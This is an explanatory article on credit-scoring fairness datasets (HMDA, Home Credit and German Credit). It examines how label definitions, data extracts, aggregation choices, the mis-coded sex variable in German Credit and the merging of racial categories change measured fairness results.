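Linking HMDA to Freddie Mac data adds payment histories, but only for loans that lenders made. The linked data therefore excludes denied applicants, as German Credit does. The "rejected" women in this study all received mortgages, but the researchers' model would have turned them down. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the predicted decision as a proxy for approval.

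### Six definitions of fairness, with different answers

Elzayn and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and Stanford University used the confidential HMDA file, which contains 415.3 million applications from 2004 to 2023. They kept 211.8 million that lenders had approved or denied. They then used the file's exact dates and full ZIP codes to match the resulting loans to McDash, a commercial database from the companies that collect mortgage payments. This produced 39.3 million matched loans made between 2004 and 2021.

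The two-year default rate was 2.3% for white borrowers, 1.8% for Asian borrowers, 5.5% for Hispanic borrowers and 8.3% for Black borrowers. These rates aren't comparable with those of Fang and colleagues, who counted any default during their observation period and included only loans from 2018.

The researchers still couldn't see what would have happened to applicants whom lenders denied, so they looked for people who had applied to several lenders. HMDA has no applicant IDs, so they used a clustering algorithm to find nearly identical applications. To check the matches, they used the fact that nobody can take out two first-lien mortgages (the loans repaid first if the borrower defaults) on the same property. If both applications in a pair led to loans, they must have come from different people. Such pairs were rare enough for the researchers to estimate that over 92% of their clusters were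 single applicants.

A person with one approval and one denial is close to the borderline, because lenders disagreed about nearly the same application. If that person got the loan, the payment history shows how the borderline case turned out. Elzayn and colleagues used these repeat applicants for two of their six definitions of fairness:

| Definition | What they compared | Result for Black applicants, relative to white applicants |
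|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Denial rates | Lenders denied them more often |
| Predictive parity | Default rates among all borrowers | They defaulted more often, by 2 to 13 points depending on the year |
| Marginal outcome test | Default rates among borrowers with one approval and one denial | They defaulted more often |
| Equalized odds, borrowers who repaid | Share of repeat applicants with every application approved | 6 points lower |
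| Equalized odds, borrowers who defaulted | Share of repeat applicants with every application approved | About the same, at roughly 15% |
| Conditional statistical parity | Denial rates among applicants with similar finances | Lenders denied them more often, but the gap depended on the controls |
| Representativeness | Share of approvals, compared with the share of the lowest-risk applicants | Slightly higher than their predicted risk would justify |

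An analyst who looks only at this market's denial rates will conclude that it disadvantages Black applicants, while one who looks only at its borderline borrowers will conclude that lenders hold Black applicants to a slightly lower standard.

Average default rates can mislead about whether a lender held both groups to the same standard. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a predicted default risk below 10%, regardless of race. If most white applicants have a risk of around 2% and most Black applicants have a risk of around 6%, Black borrowers will default more often on average even though the cutoff is the same. Testing whether the cutoff was the same requires comparing only borderline borrowers, those with a risk close to 10%. Among them, a higher default rate for Black borrowers suggests that the lender accepted more risk from them.

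But Elzayn and colleagues offer other explanations. Lenders may have programmes to approve more minority borrowers, or may consider a loan's profitability as well as its risk. Their models may also underestimate Black borrowers' risk. In the linked data, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers at every credit score, and a more complex model without race also underestimated Black borrowers' risk. A lender that applied one cutoff to such predictions would unintentionally approve riskier Black applicants.

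The equalized odds results are also limited to people who applied at least twice with nearly the same details, received at least one approval and took out a loan. Applicants whom every lender turned down still have no repayment outcome, so they can't be classified as creditworthy or not.

Elzayn and colleagues also worked out that lenders who considered only default risk would pass the marginal outcome test but generally fail the other five definitions. The real data failed the marginal outcome test and passed the comparison of borrowers who defaulted, which doesn't fit lending based only on default risk. The definitions also rank states differently. Across states, the gap in denial rates had a correlation of −0.58 with the representativeness measure, so states that look worse for Black applicants by the first tend to look better by the second. No state was among the ten fairest, or the ten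 least fair, on all six definitions.

### The dispute over missing credit scores

Most researchers have only the public file, and their main obstacle is that it omits credit scores. In a 2018 analysis of Philadelphia, Martinez found that lenders were nearly three times as likely to refuse a conventional mortgage to a Black applicant as to a white one with similar finances. The mortgage industry objected that the analysis lacked debt-to-income ratios, loan-to-value ratios and credit scores, which it said would explain the difference. Researchers could test the first two with the expanded data.

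For the new analysis, Martinez kept only conventional mortgages, which have no government insurance, from the 2019 file, and only those for people buying a home to live in. That left 2,433,071 applications that ended in a loan or a denial. Martinez then used a logistic regression to estimate the effect of race with 16 other variables held constant, including income, loan amount, property value, both ratios, the type of lender, and the neighbourhood's income level and racial make-up.

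| Group | Likelihood of denial compared with white applicants |
|---|---|
| Black | 1.8 times |
| Native American | 1.7 times |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1.5 times |
| Latino | 1.4 times |

These figures are odds ratios, which are larger than ratios of probabilities. If lenders denied 10% of white applicants, the odds of denial would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 1.8 gives 1 to 5, or a denial rate of 16.7%, which is 1.67 times as high. The difference is small here but large for the strongest predictor in the model. Applicants with debt payments of at least half their income are described as "nearly 46 times as likely" to be denied as those with low debts. An odds ratio of 46 would raise a 10% denial rate to about 84%, whereas multiplying the rate itself by 46 would give an impossible 460%.

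Martinez sent the method to four industry groups, which all criticised it for leaving out credit scores and credit histories. The American Bankers Association said that credit history can help explain why "seemingly comparable applicants" get different outcomes. The Mortgage Bankers Association added that excluding federally insured loans gave an incomplete picture, because those loans are meant for people with low credit scores and small deposits. Two of the seven lenders that Martinez singled out for wide disparities cited their own analyses. Fairway Independent said it had found no statistically significant disparities, and Movement Mortgage said its analysis did not show that it was twice as likely to deny Black and Latino applicants.

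The objection about credit scores has some merit, because a regression that omits the scores will show part of their effect as an effect of race. The CFPB found that in 2019 the median score of Black applicants was nearly 60 points below that of white applicants. For conventional loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac can buy, the gap was 35 points. Lenders cited credit history as a reason for 33% of their denials of Black applicants and 21% of their denials of white applicants.

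The confidential data suggests that the credit score explains some of the gap but not all of it. When Elzayn and colleagues also controlled for credit scores, loan terms and both ratios, the difference in denial rates between Black and white applicants shrank. It shrank again when they added the automated underwriting system's recommendation, but it did not disappear. Their largest estimate was more than six times their smallest. The Markup's figure for Black applicants is therefore probably too high, but the industry groups have not shown that a fair comparison would eliminate the gap.

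More controls don't always make the comparison fairer. Elzayn and colleagues found a smaller gap when they controlled for the property's county. But refusing a loan because of the neighbourhood is generally illegal, and comparing applicants only with others in the same county could hide that kind of discrimination. Similarly, if the software's automated recommendations are unfair to some groups, controlling for those recommendations removes the unfairness from the estimate.

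### One name for many different datasets

"HMDA" refers to hundreds of millions of records, and every study uses only some of them. For *A Unified Credit Expansion Theory on Housing Cycle*, the relevant records were originated loans, so its extract has no denials to predict. Atif and Giudici (2026), in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness*, used a single state and an older year. The extracts differ in size, period and label:

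| Study | Extract | Records | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elzayn and colleagues | United States, 2004 to 2023 | 211.8 million, with 39.3 million in the linked data | Approved or denied, and default where linked |
| Martinez | United States, 2019, conventional home purchases | 2.4 million | Originated or denied |
| Samad and colleagues | United States, 2021 | A sample | Approved or denied, with purchased loans as approved |
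| Atif and Giudici | New York State, 2017 | 446,902 | Denied or not |
| Rathod and colleagues | Chicago area, 2023 | 103,481 | Originated or denied |
| Fang and colleagues | Freddie Mac loans, 2018 | 9,195 | Default |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Five states, 2023, denied applications only | 8,373 | None needed |

Agarwal and colleagues didn't need approved applications because they compared each model's decisions on two versions of the same application. They tested four small open language models. One version kept the applicant's real neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the other used details from a mostly white neighbourhood nearby. For applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, one model denied 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the altered copies. This comparison doesn't depend on whether the lender's decision was right, but it measures only how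 a model responds to a neighbourhood, not how lenders treat groups.

The year matters most around 2018. Atif and Giudici's 2017 New York extract has income, loan amount and neighbourhood data, but no debt-to-income ratio, loan-to-value ratio or age. In the 2023 Chicago data, a high debt-to-income ratio was the strongest sign of a denial. Lenders turned down 67% of applicants who had one, 2.8 times the overall rate. A model trained on the New York extract lacks this ratio and may rely more on inputs related to race, such as the neighbourhood's minority population. Atif and Giudici found significant differences between racial groups in the errors of all four models they trained. The 2017 data can't be used to test whether those differences would remain with the newer fields.

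Column names changed too, so code written for one period may not run on data from another. Cooper and co-authors have released a cleaned version of HMDA, but many researchers still prepare their own.

Even within one year, the choice of loans can change the result. In Rathod and colleagues' Chicago extract, which includes both purchase and refinancing loans, lenders denied 38.6% of Black applicants and 20.9% of white applicants. The disparate impact ratio, which compares approval rates, is 0.78 and fails the four-fifths rule. Agarwal and colleagues cite national figures for the same year, limited to first-lien conventional loans for home purchase, with denial rates of 16.6% for Black applicants and 5.8% for white applicants. That ratio is 0.89, which passes, even though Black applicants' denial rate was 2.9 times that of white applicants nationally and only 1.8 times in Chicago. The groups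 also differ slightly, since only the national figure for white applicants excludes Hispanic people.

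## Home Credit: a Kaggle competition turned fairness dataset

Home Credit is a consumer lender founded in the Czech Republic that operates in several countries and mostly serves people with little or no credit history. In 2018 it published records of more than 300,000 loans on Kaggle and invited the site's users to predict which borrowers would have trouble repaying. The dataset is far larger than German Credit and, unlike HMDA, includes repayment outcomes.

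According to the competition text, reproduced in *Kaggle Featured*, Home Credit ran the competition because people without a credit history often end up with untrustworthy lenders, and it wanted to assess them on other evidence, such as phone and transaction records. More than 8,000 data scientists took part, according to *Wait, so loans need to be repaid?*, an account by the team that finished fifth. About 90% of the loans were cash loans.

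Home Credit deliberately left the data raw because its research team wanted to see how participants would organise it as well as model it, according to NYC Data Science Academy's *Prediction of Credit Default Risk*. The company therefore never set a standard way to combine its files into one training table, and researchers have to devise their own.

### Eight files

The competition data comes in eight files, plus a list of column descriptions. 01Founders' *Credit scoring data description*, written for a course project on the same data, explains what a row means in each:

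| File | One row is |
|---|---|
| application_train | One loan, with the label |
| application_test | One loan, without the label |
| bureau | One earlier loan from another lender, as reported to a credit bureau |
| bureau_balance | One month in the history of one of those loans |
| previous_application | One earlier application to Home Credit |
| POS_CASH_balance | One month of an earlier Home Credit cash or shop loan |
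| credit_card_balance | One month of an earlier Home Credit card |
| installments_payments | One payment, made or missed, on an earlier Home Credit loan |

The main training file has 307,511 rows and 122 columns, which hold an identifier, the label and 120 features of the borrower and the loan. The features include sex, age, education, type of income, type of employer, the amount borrowed, the regular payment and the price of the goods being bought. The test file has another 48,744 loans, but Kaggle withheld their labels to score the entries, so fairness researchers use only the training file and split it themselves.

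Baselight, a data catalogue, lists the same loans under another name, "credit EDA case study". The case study's main table also has 307,511 rows and 122 columns, but it comes with only one of the linked files, the earlier applications to Home Credit.

### What the label means

The label column, TARGET, is 1 for a borrower who had payment difficulties and 0 for everyone else. About 8% of the training loans, or roughly 25,000, are labelled 1. Home Credit's column descriptions define a payment difficulty as being more than X days late on at least one of the first Y instalments, but do not give the values of X and Y.

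Many descriptions of the data simplify what the label means. *Home Credit Default Risk Competition*, a set of teaching notebooks, explains a 1 as a loan that was not repaid. But a borrower who was late in the second month and then repaid everything could also have a 1, and one who paid the first Y instalments on time and then stopped would have a 0. *Home Loan Default*, another notebook, more accurately describes a 1 as difficulty in repaying.

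Because 92% of borrowers have the favourable label, the four-fifths rule is hard to fail, as it is for mortgage applicants with high approval rates. If 6% of one group had payment difficulties, the other group's rate would have to reach about 25% before the disparate impact ratio in the data fell below 0.8. Accuracy is just as uninformative, because approving everyone would be about 92% accurate. The neural network in *First-See-Then-Design* also reached 92% on its Home Credit test rows.

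Like German Credit, the main files cover only people who got a loan. The file of earlier applications includes ones that were approved, refused, cancelled or left unused, but only for customers who also have a loan in the main files. Anyone Home Credit always turned away is therefore missing.

### What Home Credit did not disclose

The files don't identify the country or the currency of the amounts. One column gives the relative population of the borrower's region but doesn't name the region. Dates appear only as days counted back from the application, so the years of the loans are unknown. For fairness research, the missing country is a more serious gap than the missing years, because without it a researcher can't say which discrimination law applied or use local evidence to justify assuming that men, for example, were the privileged group.

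Three of the most useful columns, EXT_SOURCE_1 to EXT_SOURCE_3, are scores from external sources that Home Credit doesn't name. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reduces the main file to 13 features that an earlier study's models had ranked as most relevant, including all three scores. If a score is based on sex, age or neighbourhood, a model can learn that information from the score even when researchers remove those columns. Since the formulas are secret, researchers can test whether the scores differ between groups but can't determine why.

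The main file also lacks the interest rate and the length of the loan. It has the amount borrowed and the regular payment, but these aren't enough to show which of two borrowers got the better deal. Suppose two people each borrow 12,000. One pays 1,100 a month for 12 months, or 13,200 in total. The other pays 600 a month for 24 months, or 14,400 in total. The main file would show the second person's lower monthly payment but not the higher total.

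### From many rows to one

A classifier needs one row per applicant, but most of the linked files have many. The bureau file alone has 1,716,428 rows, or nearly five earlier loans for each loan in the training and test files. To use it, a researcher has to collapse each person's rows into a fixed set of numbers, which is called aggregation.

Take three invented applicants. Applicant A has three earlier loans, B has one and C has none:

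| Applicant | Amount of earlier loan | Days overdue |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0 |
| A | 2,000 | 0 |
| A | 9,000 | 30 |
| B | 4,000 | 10 |

One team calculates averages and keeps only applicants who appear in the bureau file. Another counts the loans, records the longest delay, and enters zeros for anyone without a record:

| Applicant | Team 1: average amount | Team 1: average days overdue | Team 2: number of loans | Team 2: most days overdue |
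|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| B | 4,000 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| C | Dropped | Dropped | 0 | 0 |

In the first team's data, A and B are identical, so no model can distinguish them using these columns. In the second team's data, A has the longest record and the worst delay. C is missing from the first dataset, even though Home Credit wanted to understand customers without a credit history. In the second, C has zero days overdue, the same as someone who has repaid several loans on time, and only the loan count distinguishes them.

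Both teams could truthfully report that they used Home Credit with the bureau data, even though they trained on different applicants and different features. The choice of summary statistic also affects groups unequally if one group tends to have longer credit histories, because the average, maximum and total are the same for someone with a single earlier loan but differ for someone with several.

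The monthly files need two rounds of aggregation, first from months to loans and then from loans to applicants. Suppose an applicant was overdue in both months of a two-month loan but never during a ten-month loan. Pooling the months gives 2 out of 12, or 17% of months overdue. Averaging the two loans' shares gives 50%.

Some researchers leave this work to software that applies a list of summary functions, such as the count, minimum, maximum and average, to every column it can. In one demonstration, such a tool added 734 columns to the main table. If a researcher instead joins the files without aggregating them, A would appear three times and B once, so people with long histories would count for more in both the training and the fairness scores. Copies of the same person could also end up in both the training and the test rows.

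### Eight notebooks without a common input

Home Credit entered fairness research partly because few other Kaggle competitions were suitable. For *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, Biswas and Rajan (2020) found seven competitions whose data included a protected attribute. They removed those where the prediction was neither good nor bad for the person concerned, such as a contest to recommend products to customers. That left Home Credit and a contest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic.

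Biswas and Rajan chose eight popular notebooks for each, and another 24 for German Credit and two other datasets. A Kaggle notebook usually contains a participant's whole analysis, from loading the files to scoring the model. They extracted only the code for building, training and evaluating the best model, and preprocessed the data the same way for all models on a given dataset. They then measured how fairly the models treated men and women, with men as the privileged group.

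A year later, in *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) studied how individual preprocessing steps affect fairness, which meant examining the notebooks' own data preparation. They started with the same 40 models but dropped all eight for Home Credit, explaining that the data was spread over several files and the models did not use the same ones. If one notebook uses only the main file and another adds the bureau records, a difference between their fairness scores could come from the preparation steps or from the extra data.

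Differences between Home Credit models in the 2020 study may also come partly from their input data. Encoding sex and filling blanks in the same way doesn't give two models the same input if they start from different files.

The 2020 paper lists 240 features for Home Credit without explaining the figure, while the main file has 122 columns. The most likely explanation is that each category in the file's text columns got its own yes/no column. One of those text columns, type of employer, has dozens of categories, and encoding them all this way would expand the file to about 240 columns. If so, the paper's count describes only the main file, after preprocessing.

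### Few fairness papers, and a shared extract

Few recent fairness papers use Home Credit. Majumdar and colleagues used it in 2025, and *First-See-Then-Design* used it in 2026, but the papers share two authors and use the same extract. The extract leaves out the linked files, keeps 13 features and the label from the main file, and drops every row with a missing value. That leaves 98,859 loans, slightly under a third of the original total.

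Larger comparisons tend to leave Home Credit out. It meets the criteria Giang and colleagues set (a protected attribute, a label and more than 500 rows) but isn't among their five datasets. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* uses four other credit datasets, and *findr* (2026), which proposes a credit-scoring model meant to be both fair and easy to interpret, uses eight. One of those eight contains 233,154 vehicle loans, so size alone is unlikely to put researchers off. Having to join Home Credit's files may be one reason, although researchers can avoid this by using only the main file.

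The two papers that do use Home Credit show how an undisclosed fact can affect a result. Majumdar and colleagues treat the amount and the regular payment as decisions by the lender. They ask what terms a woman would have received had she been a man, and whether those terms would have changed her chances of repaying. To estimate the interest that borrowers pay, they needed the length of the loan, so they assumed that every loan lasted 15 years:

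interest = monthly payment × 12 × 15 − amount borrowed

For the invented borrower who repays 12,000 at 1,100 a month for a year, the real interest is 1,200. The formula gives 186,000.

*First-See-Then-Design* uses the same formula for the lender's gain from a repaid loan and sets the loss from a default at 0.1% of the amount borrowed. For that 12,000 loan, the lender would gain 186,000 if the borrower repaid and lose 12 if the borrower defaulted. The lender would then expect to profit from approving anyone with more than about a 1 in 15,500 chance of repaying.

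This matters for the paper's main finding that lenders can sometimes improve the balance between profit and fairness by making decisions partly at random. Such a lender gives each applicant a chance of approval that rises with the predicted chance of repayment, instead of applying a strict cutoff. The paper measures the range of available compromises between the lender's profit and equal benefit for the two groups. When the lender had to use one rule for both groups, randomness made that range about 25 times as large on the Home Credit test rows, but only 5% larger on German Credit.

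According to the paper's theory, randomness helps most with this kind of fairness when the lender gains much more from a repaid loan than it loses from a default. In Home Credit, the assumed 15 years and the 0.1% loss create that imbalance. According to the paper, other values could change the size of the improvement but not the theoretical results. The theory may well hold, but the 25-fold figure is poor evidence of what a real lender could achieve.

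In 2024 Home Credit held a second Kaggle competition, this time for a model whose predictions stay reliable over time. *Predicting Loan Default* (Medina and Kong, 2024), a student project on the new data, reports that about 3.14% of the loans ended in default and that many values are missing. The new dataset also comes as linked tables, some with several rows per case, so researchers who switch to it will face the same choices about how to aggregate the rows.

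## Sex: a field that cannot always be recovered

German Credit records sex only in a code that combines it with marital status, so researchers who want to compare women with men have to split the code. Sex cannot always be recovered this way because, according to the corrected code table, one category contains both women and single men. The Statlog code table assigns each category to one sex, and everyone it labels as female comes from that mixed category.

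### Splitting the code

A typical script reads the code in each row, looks up the sex in the Statlog table, and writes "male" or "female" in a new column. IBM's AIF360 toolkit does this when it loads the data, then drops the original column and, by default, makes men the privileged group. Anyone who loads German Credit this way, or uses the simplified file on OpenML, gets a sex column and may never see the code behind it.

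| Code | Statlog meaning | Corrected meaning | Borrowers | Bad loans | Sex in AIF360 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A91 | Divorced or separated man | Divorced or separated man | 50 | 20 | Male |
| A92 | Divorced, separated or married woman | Woman who is not single, or single man | 310 | 109 | Female |
| A93 | Single man | Married or widowed man | 548 | 146 | Male |
| A94 | Married or widowed man | Single woman | 92 | 25 | Male |
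| A95 | Single woman | Not used | 0 | 0 | Female |

The Statlog table has a code for single women, but none of the 1,000 borrowers has that code, which suggests that something is wrong with the data.

With the corrected meanings, 598 borrowers (59.8%) are certainly men and 92 (9.2%) are certainly women. The other 310 (31%) could be either. AIF360's "female" group consists of these 310 people, and its "male" group includes all 92 known women.

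According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, sex "cannot be recovered" from the German Credit variable that combines it with marital status. The repository adds that widows are hard to place, because the corrected code table doesn't list them in any of the categories for women.

### How the gap changes

With the Statlog split, 35.2% of "women" and 27.7% of "men" had bad loans. *Fairness in Machine Learning with Tractable Models* (2019) describes this difference as women being 27% more likely to get a "bad" score. The paper uses sex for its first experiments partly because it is "a simple binary criterion".

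The corrected codes allow several other comparisons:

| Who counts as a woman | Women with bad loans | Men with bad loans | Gap (women minus men) | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statlog split | 109 of 310 (35.2%) | 191 of 690 (27.7%) | +7.5 points | 0.90 |
| Only people whose sex is known | 25 of 92 (27.2%) | 166 of 598 (27.8%) | −0.6 points | 1.01 |
| All 310 ambiguous people are women | 134 of 402 (33.3%) | 166 of 598 (27.8%) | +5.6 points | 0.92 |
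| All 310 ambiguous people are men | 25 of 92 (27.2%) | 275 of 908 (30.3%) | −3.1 points | 1.04 |

The gap almost disappears among borrowers whose sex is known. Which sex appears to have more bad loans then depends on which group the ambiguous borrowers are placed in.

These figures don't show that women and men in the sample repaid equally well. Only 92 people are known to be women, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap in the second row runs from about 10 points in women's favour to 9 points in men's. If three more of those 92 women had had bad loans, the reversal in the last row would disappear, and the women's rate would be slightly higher than the men's.

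The true rates could also fall outside the range in the table, because the ambiguous group probably contains both women and men. If all its bad loans went to women and all its good loans to men, 66.7% of women and 20.8% of men would have had bad loans. In the opposite case, the rates would be 8.5% for women and 38.9% for men. Neither extreme is plausible, but the sex code alone doesn't rule out either one.

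The usual 7.5-point gap is the difference between people with code A92 and everyone else. Marital status may explain part of it. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* reports that the "women" in German Credit tended to be younger and to have spent less time in their jobs. Both differences would be unsurprising, since this group includes single men and the comparison group is mostly married and widowed men. Le Quy and colleagues found a direct statistical link between sex and age in the dataset, which could have the same explanation.

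### The practice in recent papers

The paper on tractable models appeared in May 2019, before UCI released the corrected data. Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that use sex from German Credit as a protected attribute, even though the corrected data was available by then. They write that the fairness community did not seem to have noticed the correction.

The February 2024 version of *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* still compares 310 "women" with 690 "men". It tests six kinds of model for gender discrimination and finds that most pass when gender is not an input, but a neural network fails even then. Under the corrected codes, the network's result shows a difference between A92 borrowers and the rest, which may not be a difference between women and men. *Management Science* published the paper in January 2026.

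*First-See-Then-Design*, from April 2026, also builds its gender column from the Statlog categories. It puts single and divorced or separated men in one group and women with the same marital statuses in the other. The description doesn't mention Statlog's "married or widowed" men. According to the corrected table, those 92 people are the single women, the only borrowers in the dataset who are certainly female. The script either counted them as men or dropped them.

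In November 2026, *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* used a different division, with "Male Single" as the privileged group and "Female / Non-Single" as the unprivileged one. Even with the Statlog meanings, the second group includes married and divorced men, so the division doesn't compare the sexes. With the corrected meanings, the first group can't be formed, because single men share a code with some of the women. If the paper used Statlog's code for single men, its privileged group actually consists of married and widowed men. In the full dataset, 26.6% of them had bad loans, compared with 34.1% of everyone else.

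That paper examines how much rejected applicants would have to change to get approved. Its German Credit test set had only 14 rejected people in the unprivileged group and 22 in the privileged group, so moving a few people from one group to the other could change the result considerably.

Other copies of the data split the code in still other ways. *Credit Score Data From a South German Bank* (2019), the documentation for an R package that takes its data from a statistics textbook, lists 402 women and 598 men, which is possible only if all 310 ambiguous people are counted as women. The same copy has a column for whether a person lives alone, with 360 who do and 640 who don't. These totals imply that the 92 single women are recorded as not living alone.

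A copy of German Credit on Hugging Face has a gender column that contradicts the Statlog labels in at least its first two rows. The first borrower, a 67-year-old, appears as female, but is listed as a single man in Statlog and as a married or widowed man in the corrected table. If the sexes are swapped throughout the file, every gap between them will have the opposite sign from the one in a paper that used AIF360.

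### Can a mislabelled group still be used to compare algorithms?

Fabris and colleagues advise against using sex from German Credit in fairness research. A new mitigation method can still be tested on the column, because it needs only two values and a gap to reduce, and it does the same calculations whatever the column is called. Fabris and colleagues write that the coding errors are not necessarily a problem for someone who only wants to evaluate a method, but that fairness researchers should care about the context of their data.

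The defence works for the narrow claim that one method reduces the gap between A92 borrowers and the rest more than another does on these loans. If two equally accurate methods leave gaps of 0.02 and 0.05, the first did better, and renaming the column wouldn't change either number.

Simson and colleagues found that the ranking of mitigation methods can change with the protected attribute. A ranking based on A92 is therefore weak evidence for a ranking based on sex, even among the same borrowers, and the first method may not also do better at reducing a gap between women and men.

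A method may also have a different effect from the one the paper reports. Suppose it closes the gap by approving 20 more people from AIF360's "female" group and 20 fewer from its "male" group. The paper would report that the method had helped women, but an unknown number of the newly approved people would be single men. If the refusals fell evenly across the "male" group, about three of the newly refused people would be single women.

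The defence fails completely when a calculation depends on what the groups mean. In one experiment on German Credit, *First-See-Then-Design* assumes that female applicants benefit more than male applicants from receiving and repaying a loan. With these codes, some of that extra benefit would go to single men. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* looks for variables that may stand in for gender. In this dataset, a variable could be flagged because it separates single people from married ones.

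Researchers who only need two groups would do better to use age, which the file records directly, or to keep the A92 split and describe it as a comparison between one code and the others.

### Couples and missing answers in HMDA

HMDA records sex separately, so researchers don't have to extract it from another variable. The difficulty is that one application can have two applicants. Since 2018, the fields for the applicant's and co-applicant's sex have used these codes:

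| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Male |
| 2 | Female |
| 3 | Not provided, in an application by mail, internet or telephone |
| 4 | Not applicable, for example because the applicant is a company |
| 5 | No co-applicant (used only in the co-applicant field) |
| 6 | The applicant selected both male and female |

If someone applies in person and declines to state their sex, the lender has to record one based on their appearance or surname. A separate column marks these cases, so researchers can check whether they affect a result.

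The public file also has a column that combines the two fields into four categories: male, female, joint, and not available. "Joint" mainly means that a man and a woman applied together. Researchers can drop these applications, keep them as a third group, or use only the sex of the person listed first.

The last option can create a gap between groups that lenders treated identically. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply alone, and lenders approve 80 of each. Another 200 applications come from couples, and lenders approve 90% of them regardless of who is listed first. The man is listed first in 160 of these applications and the woman in 40:

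| | Man listed first | Woman listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Applied alone | 100 | 100 |
| Approved | 80 | 80 |
| Applied as a couple | 160 | 40 |
| Approved | 144 | 36 |
| Total approval rate | 86.2% | 82.9% |

The statistical parity difference is 0.033, although men and women who applied alone had the same approval rate and the order of names made no difference for couples. The gap arises because couples, who often have two incomes, made up a larger share of the "male" group.

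Dropping couples avoids this problem but limits the study to people who applied alone. It can also remove much of the data. In Fang and colleagues' linked mortgage data, 43% of the matched loans had no borrower recorded as male or female. These were probably a mix of joint applications and applications with no recorded sex, so the study's findings about women and men may not apply to couples.

### Which sex is privileged in Home Credit?

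Home Credit's main training file has a gender column with 202,448 women, 105,059 men and four people coded "XNA", a sentinel value that stands for missing information. Software treats "XNA" as ordinary text, so a script that drops rows with blank cells will keep these four people. If the script then codes women as 0 and everyone else as 1, it will count them as men, though four rows out of 307,511 can hardly affect a fairness score.

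The choice of the privileged group matters more. About 7.0% of the women had payment difficulties, compared with 10.1% of the men, so women have the higher base rate of the favorable outcome. Biswas and Rajan nevertheless made men the privileged group, which gives a statistical parity difference of −0.031 and a disparate impact ratio of 1.03 in the data. Making women the privileged group changes these figures to +0.031 and 0.97.

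A researcher might choose men as the privileged group because women have historically faced discrimination in lending, and because the researcher may want the same privileged group in every dataset. But without knowing the country, the researcher can't support this choice with local evidence. Another researcher might choose women because they repaid more often. But as in German Credit, the file contains only approved loans, so women's lower default rate could result from stricter approval standards for women.

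The equalized odds difference avoids the question because it uses the absolute size of each gap. Other measures count only disadvantages to the unprivileged group. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* uses one of these to compare how much rejected people would have to change:

burden = max(0, average change for the unprivileged group − average change for the privileged group)

Suppose the average change is 0.20 for rejected women and 0.30 for rejected men. The burden is zero and the model appears fair if women are the unprivileged group, but the burden is 0.10 if men are.

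The same paper treats men as the privileged group in a dataset of Taiwanese credit card customers. As in Home Credit, men there defaulted more often than women, at 24.2% compared with 20.8%, according to Le Quy and colleagues. Yet the paper reports that its three models without bias mitigation gave women the favourable prediction only 57% to 72% as often as men. The most likely explanation is that the paper counted a predicted default as the favourable outcome. If so, the models predicted default less often for women, and a mitigation method that raised the ratio to 1 would have removed an advantage that women had.

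## Race and ethnicity: how merging groups changes the measured gap

Of the three datasets, only HMDA records race. German Credit has a column for foreign workers, and Home Credit has nothing comparable. A single HMDA mortgage application can have up to 20 codes for race and ethnicity, but most fairness methods accept only two groups, so researchers combine some applicants into one group and drop others. The same applications can pass or fail the four-fifths rule depending on how they are grouped and which are dropped.

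### From 20 columns to one

HMDA data record race and ethnicity separately. Ethnicity means only whether a person is Hispanic or Latino, so a Hispanic applicant can be of any race. The field list in the CFPB's *Public HMDA* has five race columns and five ethnicity columns for the applicant, and another ten for a co-applicant, because people can choose more than one answer. The five main race codes are white, Black, Asian, Pacific Islander (including Native Hawaiian) and American Indian (including Alaska Native). There are also finer codes for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, such as Korean or Samoan. Before the 2018 expansion, each person could have up to five races but only one ethnicity, according to NCRC, a US fair-lending advocacy group.

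The CFPB also adds a derived column that reduces all the race codes to a single category. Its rules are in *Derived Fields Categorization 2018 Onward* (2020), a page on the agency's GitHub wiki:

| Applicant | Co-applicant | Derived race |
|---|---|---|
| Black | None | Black |
| Black and white | None | Black |
| Black and Asian | None | 2 or more minority races |
| White | White | White |
| Black | White | Joint |
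| Black | Asian | Black |
| Asian | Black | Asian |

The "Joint" category applies only when one applicant is white and the other belongs to a minority race. When a Black person and an Asian person apply together, the category depends on who is listed first. Ethnicity has its own derived column, so "White" in the race column includes white Hispanic people unless the researcher filters them out.

Researchers who build their own categories can put the same person in different groups. Samad and colleagues use only the first race field and the first ethnicity field. If a lender entered "white" first and "Black" second for someone applying alone, that applicant is white in the study's data but Black in the CFPB's derived column. Samad and colleagues also class anyone with a Hispanic code as Hispanic, whatever their race, and treat people who didn't state their ethnicity as non-Hispanic.

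### Common ways to make two groups

| Comparison | Whom it merges | Whom it drops |
|---|---|---|
| White and Black | Hispanic and non-Hispanic people within each race | Asian, American Indian, Pacific Islander, multiracial and joint |
| Non-Hispanic white and Black | Nobody across races | The same groups, plus Hispanic white people |
| White and everyone else | All minority groups, and usually joint applications | Nobody with a recorded race |
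| Non-Hispanic white and everyone else | All minority groups and Hispanic white people | Nobody with a recorded race and ethnicity |
| Black and everyone else | White people and all other minorities | Nobody with a recorded race |

In fairness research generally, the most common choice is to compare Black and white people. Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, examined 60 papers from the first three years of FAccT, a leading fairness conference. Of the 24 papers that used specific racial categories, 11 compared Black and white people, three compared white people with everyone else, and two compared Black people with everyone else. The 24 papers used 14 different sets of categories, and only nine gave a reason for their choice.

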